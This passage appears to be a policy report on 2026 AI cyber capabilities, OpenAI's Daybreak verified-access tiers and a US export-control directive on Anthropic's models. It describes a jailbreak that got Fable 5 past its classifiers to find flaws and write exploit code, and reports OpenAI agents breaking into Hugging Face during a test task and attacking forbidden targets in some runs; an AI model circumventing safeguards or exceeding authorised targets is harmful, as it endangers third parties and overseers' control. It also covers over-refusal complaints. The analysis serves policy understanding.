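But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the Glasswing partners had a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about writing exploits, and estimated that the partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range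 of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The two models had looked similar partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the older tests.

Publicly released American models had caught up with the stronger version by the summer. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. It reports that four publicly released models with private weights had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on this test in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Mythos 5. The lead was therefore about four months at most. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get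 past.

There is less evidence about Google. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, but Gemini 3 Pro is an older model and its score does not show when Google caught up.

The gap between the best private models and open-weight models matters most for misuse, because anyone can download an open-weight model and its developer cannot enforce safeguards or revoke access. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI warned that these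 results did not show how soon open-weight models would repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview had made.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts in July. It was still far behind at writing exploits. Tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Other evaluators found a larger gap. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, and the security firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage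 attacks.

The clearest match was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, followed by its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to reach that level, in tests on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. So for long attacks, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted at most about seven months from April. For writing exploits, the lead may have lasted as little as four months, if Anthropic's single test of GLM-5.3 is a fair guide.

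Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave similar estimates on 30 November. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The first estimate fits the evidence on Mythos Preview well. The second is a little longer than AISI's 4 to 7 months, but Amodei was writing about AI in general and AISI measured only cyber skills.

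### The dates for one flaw

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that forged security certificates. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Anthropic's May report gave no discovery date. If the model found the flaw on 7 April, Anthropic told the maintainers that day, and they took the average two weeks to patch it, the patch would have come out on 21 April. It was out by 22 May, when Anthropic described the flaw as patched.

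Anthropic's usual rules would allow it to publish the technical details about 45 days after the patch. That would be 5 June if the patch came out on the assumed date, and 6 July at the latest, which is also 90 days after the assumed discovery.

It is also uncertain which generally available model was the first that could find this flaw. If GPT-5.5 could, an assumption based on its general test results, the public had such a model by 30 April, and wolfSSL users had nine days to install the patch. But if the patch came out on 22 May, attackers could have searched for the flaw for three weeks before any repair existed. If the task needed a model as strong as the partners' version of Mythos Preview, users may have had until late July, or about three months. Nine days is very little time to update billions of devices, and three months may not be enough for all of them.

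Users were also lucky that this flaw got through triage. If the model found another flaw on the same day and it was still waiting for triage in November, the head start did not help the users of that software.

### Whether existing models could have found the same flaws

Some security researchers think there was little to withhold. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that the common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "is just not true" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He had earlier pointed to AISI's results for GPT-5.5, and to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding (instructions and software that guide it through the work) (Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

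Others ran their own tests. AISLE reported that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) describes a test in which open-weight models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75. Two of those findings matched Anthropic's examples. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which researchers said that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding.

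These tests are weaker than they look, because Anthropic had already announced the flaws. Recognising a flaw that someone has located is much easier than finding an unknown one in a large body of code. Still, cheap models can partly compensate by running many searches at once.

The data-transfer tool curl is a fairer test, since nobody knew in advance what Mythos Preview would find there. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find, though that also suggests the earlier scanners were already good.

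Epoch AI assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly far better than earlier models at writing exploits. It was less sure about finding flaws, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which is valuable when human checking is the bottleneck.

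Anthropic accepted part of the sceptics' case. In May it pointed other organisations to public models, but said they missed the most sophisticated flaws and could not exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview. If that is right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public did little to stop attackers from finding ordinary flaws, but more to stop them from turning those flaws into working attacks. The delay probably helped a company like Mozilla, which could repair its software within weeks. It helped the open-source projects much less, because most of the flaws reported to them were still unpatched when open-weight models caught up.

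## How OpenAI's Daybreak programme verifies its users

OpenAI lets people who do security work apply for looser safeguards, and decides after checking who they are and what they plan to do. This scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. Anthropic hand-picked most of its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI still hand-picks the first users of its most permissive models, so the two companies differ mainly in what they offer ordinary security teams and individual researchers.

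### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI began the programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, classifiers looked for suspicious requests and sent the riskiest to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions like these had got in the way of legitimate work. It gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone planning to repair the code or attack it. Users who proved their identity would face fewer restrictions, and a few research teams could get more permissive models by invitation.

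On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It could analyse compiled software for malware and flaws without the source code. OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but only users in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it had trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI introduced Daybreak in the same month, according to The Hacker News (2026). A June update made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable, raising the share of known flaws it reproduced in the CyberGym test from 81.8% for the preview to 85.6%. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30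 partners had the updated version at first.

OpenAI introduced the current tiers on 10 August. Their names come from security jargon, in which a blue team defends a system against a red team. Daybreak Blue gives users access to some of OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. The first was GPT-5.6-Cyber, and some customers have had access to GPT-6 Cyber since 5 November.

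### The argument for verifying many users

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to base access on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time. It argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a capability that is too dangerous for an anonymous user may be acceptable for a verified one. It also saw reaching defenders first as urgent because it expected other developers to make similar models widely available soon, some with open weights.

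Fouad Matin, who researches cybersecurity for OpenAI, argued to reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's tighter rollout of Mythos Preview. Anthropic left European banks waiting for months, which is evidence for Matin's view.

OpenAI applies the principle much less to its strongest security models. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and the June update went to a group smaller than the original Glasswing group. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* described OpenAI as opening its security model to thousands of developers, but most of them were getting ordinary models with fewer blocks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days after the April launch, describes the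 company's practice more accurately. It says access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

The criteria are also partly subjective. OpenAI's current help page includes "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which resembles Anthropic's practice of favouring organisations whose software many people rely on. People OpenAI has never heard of can still apply. An individual who fails verification may be able to try again, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

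### Which models refuse less

Approval does not loosen the safeguards on every model. The help page sets out the current arrangement as follows.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
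| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The older GPT-5.5-Cyber remains open only to customers who already have it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

A customer with only Blue approval therefore has to choose between the newest general models with full safeguards and somewhat older ones that refuse less. This affects individuals most, because OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from businesses and other organisations, with a few exceptions so far. An independent researcher can pass all of OpenAI's checks for individuals and still get no fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers.

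Even within Red, GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. OpenAI rates the model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In an early search of Firefox, it found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributed the small first group of users to concern about misuse.

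The Critical rating does not fully explain why GPT-6 Cyber needs an extra approval, because GPT-6 Astra has the same rating and any Red organisation can use it with fewer refusals without further approval. The security firm Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Red organisations without the extra approval therefore miss a fairly narrow advantage, and perhaps only briefly, since OpenAI said at the launch that every Red customer would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

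### From approval to a working request

After OpenAI approves an organisation, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or software projects. Even then, they apply only to requests that specify them.

For employees who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through their ChatGPT accounts, the owner of the company's workspace assigns Blue or Red to certain roles. Employees in those roles see a Daybreak switch in the app. The switch is off by default, and while it is off the model applies its standard safeguards.

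Before software can use Daybreak through the API, an owner of the organisation's account must enable it for a specific project. The owner of a single project cannot do this, and the default project in every account is not eligible. The software must then use that project's API key, name the exact model and include a setting that specifies Blue or Red. Without this setting, a model such as GPT-6.1 Terra keeps its standard safeguards. Specifying Red does not switch the request to a Cyber model, and naming a Cyber model does not grant access to it.

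These steps are a nuisance, and much of OpenAI's troubleshooting page is about customers who have missed one, but they also limit what an attacker can gain. A large company may have hundreds of API keys, many of them in products for its customers. Under OpenAI's rules, only keys from internal security projects should give access to the looser safeguards, so an intruder who steals any other key gets the same model as the public. Employees get the looser safeguards only when they switch them on for a task.

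### The security rules

Individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, processed by an outside company, Persona (Willison, 2026). They must also be at least 18, hold a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security capabilities, the defensive work they plan to do and the account they will use.

Individuals also need a physical security key. In May, OpenAI announced that from June individuals who used its most permissive models would have to switch on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires phishing-resistant login. In August it went further and required hardware keys for every individual in Daybreak, giving existing users until 1 October to comply. OpenAI accepts only keys whose login credential cannot be copied off the device, and the key must prove its model when the user registers it. A passkey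 (a login credential that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Someone who removes their last qualifying key can lose Daybreak access and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass these protections for someone who is locked out. This stops an attacker from persuading staff to let them in, but a careless owner could also lose the account permanently.

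The hardware-key rule applies differently to employees whose organisation holds the approval. In May, OpenAI let organisations simply attest that their staff used phishing-resistant login. For Red, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now requires enforced single sign-on, in which employees reach OpenAI only through their employer's login system. This lets an employer cut off someone who leaves, but it makes OpenAI's protection depend on how well the employer runs that system.

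GPT-6 Cyber has stricter rules. By default, its API accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has approved, so a stolen key should not work from a criminal's own computer. This would not stop an intruder who is already inside an approved network. The people who reportedly got into Mythos Preview used a supplier's environment, and requests from such an environment might well come from an approved address. Projects under zero data retention generally also need a set-up called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI verifies the required security set-up before it lets an organisation use the model.

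OpenAI allows approved customers to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or put it into products for outside users. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud need the same approval from OpenAI as other customers.

The one large exception to the ban on outside use is a separate partner scheme, which lets security and consulting firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco, Accenture and IBM build Blue or Red models into their products and services. OpenAI said in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that access to the model stays with the partner and does not pass to its customer. The scheme helps firms that could never run such a model themselves. But OpenAI has vetted only the partner, and it said that the safeguards for each job "can include" identity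 checks, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. A partner that is careless about its clients could therefore undo some of the vetting.

OpenAI has told some individual Blue users that it corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed their access, and that it would consider new applications from them. It apologised but did not explain the error on its help page or say how many people were affected. The error probably let some of them in without a valid check, since OpenAI's remedy was to remove them and check them again.

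### One request at three levels

In May, OpenAI showed what its three access levels did using the example of a company's security tester who wants to know whether attackers could exploit a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The models have since changed, but the three levels correspond roughly to today's Standard, Blue and Red.

The tester asked for a working exploit and notes on how to use it. At the default level, GPT-5.5's safeguards either flagged the request as a possible cybersecurity risk or let the model reply with safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, the notes, and a deliberately vulnerable server to try the exploit on. The tester can then confirm that a patch works by attacking a copy of the server with and without it.

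The tester then asked each model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered a plan for checking the company's systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to find likely weak points on the site, try the exploit and record the results. It successfully tested the program on a local copy.

So the middle level allowed the model to write an exploit for a known flaw, but the tester needed the top level to use it on a live system. Work on new flaws also seems to require Red. When the current tiers launched, SiliconANGLE reported that Red, but not Blue, covered working out whether a newly discovered vulnerability was exploitable.

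Today the tester could do the laboratory work using GPT-6 Sol with Blue switched on. Before the tester could attack the live site, the company would need Red approval and a project with Red enabled. The tester would also have to specify both Red and a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber in the request.

The request in the May example was one short sentence and an address, and did not prove that the person asking owned the website. At this level, OpenAI relies on what it learned about the customer beforehand, the customer's legal promise to stay within authorised work, and monitoring.

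### What OpenAI's own test measured

OpenAI measured the difference between the tiers with a test of its own, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test counts how often a model carries out requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together, getting around a login system or turning an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reported these results:

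| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI built the test from the kind of request that it reserves for Red, so the 2% is weak evidence that Blue is of little use. Blue is meant for more routine work, such as reviewing code, studying malware and checking patches. The test does not measure how many refusals Blue removes in that work, and OpenAI did not publish a similar figure for it. That figure would be more useful than the 2% to a security team choosing between the tiers.

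Blue removes the separate classifiers that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate hardly changed. Nearly all the remaining refusals must therefore come from the model's own training, which is why OpenAI trained a different model for Red. An attacker who got past the classifiers on the public version of Sol would still face a model that refuses most of these requests, so jailbreaking the classifiers would be less useful than it would be with Anthropic's Fable models.

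The test counts answers regardless of their quality. OpenAI's other results suggest that GPT-5.6-Cyber was more likely to answer than GPT-5.6 Sol but not consistently more skilled. It did better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to reports that were sometimes too short. On ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit on the number of steps.

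That last result is odd because Sol refused 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests, yet it was also the company's best model at writing a difficult kind of exploit. The two tests were different, and Sol may accept a task set up as a contained exercise but refuse a direct request for an attack tool. If so, the completion rates depend a good deal on the wording and setting of the prompts. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many prompts the test contained or how it chose them.

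A 95% completion rate also does not show that the model can tell honest users from criminals. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password store and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies, which could let a thief into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue. Red teams need such tools to imitate real intruders, but the model will rarely stop someone who gained access under a false identity.

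### Complaints about refusals

Security professionals have mostly complained that the models refuse too much. Before the April launch, some of OpenAI's partners said that earlier GPT models sometimes refused to answer dual-use questions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates on leading models from several companies. GPT-5.5-Cyber's results support their complaint. OpenAI made that model for vetted specialists, but it complied with only 57.3% of advanced requests.

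OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber and said the higher completion rate addressed this feedback. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner and OpenAI published the comment, so it is not independent evidence.

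Approved customers can still have requests refused. Classifiers may block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model may decline a request that looks offensive or ambiguous. OpenAI asks customers to report clearly defensive requests that it blocks by mistake, but warns them not to include secrets or the names of targets. This makes some mistakes hard to explain, since a customer may need to name the target to show that the work is legitimate.

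### Doubts about identity checks

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting access is a practical response to a model that can write exploits, but objects that the benefits go to companies that can afford compliance contracts. The volunteers who maintain the open-source software under those companies' products have no such budget. They receive the bug reports that the vetted companies' tools produce, and they will be exposed when equivalent models become widely available.

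OpenAI has partly addressed this. By April its Codex for Open Source scheme had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects, and selected maintainers of critical projects can get further tools and credits. Individual maintainers can also apply for Blue. But O'Shei is right about the strongest models, because Red is closed to individual applicants.

Another doubt is whether identity checks predict how someone will behave. A person with a genuine ID may still have bad intentions, and an honest employee can lose control of an account. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them in combination with its other safeguards. The checks do make misuse harder and riskier, since a criminal has to use a traceable identity or steal a well-protected account. OpenAI has not published how many applicants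 it rejects or how often it catches approved users breaking the rules, so outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work.

Vetting users also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task in a test environment. No outsider had misused them. OpenAI responded by training GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the targets a researcher authorises. It also built a test in which the model works on a hard problem surrounded by easy targets that it must leave alone. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations when GPT-6 Cyber was given the instructions.

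The model that stays within bounds more reliably still needs separate approval because it is also more capable. OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every customer in Red on the day it announced these results.

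## How the US government came to approve customers in June 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their restricted models, although the White House had objected in April to Anthropic's plan to expand Project Glasswing. In June the government took over some of these decisions. It invited developers to show it new models early, then barred foreigners from two models Anthropic had just launched. By the end of the month, officials were approving customers for both companies.

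### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The administration had reportedly also considered making reviews of new models mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call (2026).

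The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building would count as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

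News reports disagree about what comes after the 30 days. PBS News and ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) said it was a model's public release, while Roll Call said it was release to trusted partners. The order's text supports Roll Call's version, since it gives the government access before developers "release such models to other trusted partners". The order sets no time limit for the partners' stage, so a developer that followed the framework could keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days. It could also release the model sooner, since 30 days is a maximum.

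Developers could choose whether to take part. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeated this and added that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". But the statement covered only powers that agencies might claim under that part of the order. Another clause preserved their existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement.

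Other parts of the order were meant to widen access. Trump told the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few organisations of this size had been in Glasswing's first group. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

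### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

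At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a government licence to let any foreign person use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply and that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in the letter. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

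A rule about nationality is very hard to apply to an online service. An IP address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, so Anthropic cannot use it to distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American at the next desk. Even a passport check would misclassify lawful permanent residents, who hold foreign passports but do not count as foreign under the export rules.

Business customers make the problem harder because one API key can carry requests from a company's entire staff, or from everyone who uses a product the company sells. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, its guide for affected companies, that a foreign employee or contractor might reach the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. To obey the rule precisely, Anthropic would have needed to know the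 nationality of its customers' employees, and sometimes of the people who used its customers' products.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Reddie observed that a complete shutdown might also serve a political purpose, and it did make the directive more visible. But Anthropic had little choice in the time available with Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had a better chance of sorting Mythos 5 users by nationality, since only a small number of vetted organisations had that model. Two weeks later the government took roughly this approach, using a list of organisations to restore access to Mythos 5.

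### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a California firm gives controlled design documents to an Indian engineer in its office, the law can treat this as an export to India.

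The Commerce Department's export bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the June directive was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

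The law applies most clearly to a model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights has the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign employee could plausibly be a deemed export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and the export bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations do not cover. The bureau also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release of it (Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

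Commerce could reply that a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A working exploit sent to a user abroad might then be an export, even though the model stays in an American data centre. The weakness is that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including answers about cooking or tax, and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to build.

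Commerce could also argue that access to Claude gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can train a rival model on Claude's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from a compiled program to something like its source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes compiled programs. If sharing a compiled program does not count as releasing its source code, then allowing access that makes distillation possible probably should not count as releasing the model.

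The specific legal grounds Lutnick gave were also odd. He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried him. He also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits better. Overall, the directive was easiest to justify legally for foreign employees who handled the weights and hardest to justify for paying customers. This was awkward for the government, because some of those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

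Others soon challenged the directive. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the directive's legal and factual basis. In the letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which technical tests supported the decision, whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government. Among other things, it argued that the models were informational materials, which a related sanctions law protects from controls.

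### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account of the administration's reasons. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, but also wrote that the administration wanted the flaw fixed and Fable 5 back on general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ (2026)).

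Sacks also blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. He said on a podcast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". The criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic had spent two months telling governments that a model of this kind was too dangerous for the public, and then released one to the public behind classifiers. Officials who took the warning seriously had reason to worry about any report that the classifiers had failed.

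Anthropic described the same jailbreak very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, AI companies would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely, since none can prevent every jailbreak.

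Anthropic later tested this and found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration exploit. The technique had worked on Fable 5 partly because Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, in order to catch as many dangerous ones as possible. A user who gets one of those probably harmless requests past the classifiers receives an answer that Anthropic meant to block, but that answer might not help an attacker.

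These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong interest in the result. But Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own researchers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department had cited no technical findings against the safeguards.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action". He had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He added that if the administration wanted to beat China in AI, the ban was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

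Stamos's claim is a little too strong if taken literally, because the bypass was real and Anthropic thought it worth training a new classifier to block it. But he was probably right about what mattered most, since the evidence suggests that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The UK AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak would have been a better reason for concern, because a universal jailbreak could expose the abilities that set Fable 5 apart from other models.

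Some people suspected that politics played a part. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a national security risk during a dispute over the use of AI in war, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new directive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber skills. This shows unequal treatment but does not prove a political motive, since officials had received a specific report about Fable 5.

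The two sides also had no shared scale for measuring a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed to score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score very low for added capability if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score higher for ease of use because it was a fairly ordinary request. Such a scale would let officials and developers discuss a jailbreak using the same criteria, though it would not settle whether to recall a model.

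### The approved customers of 26 June

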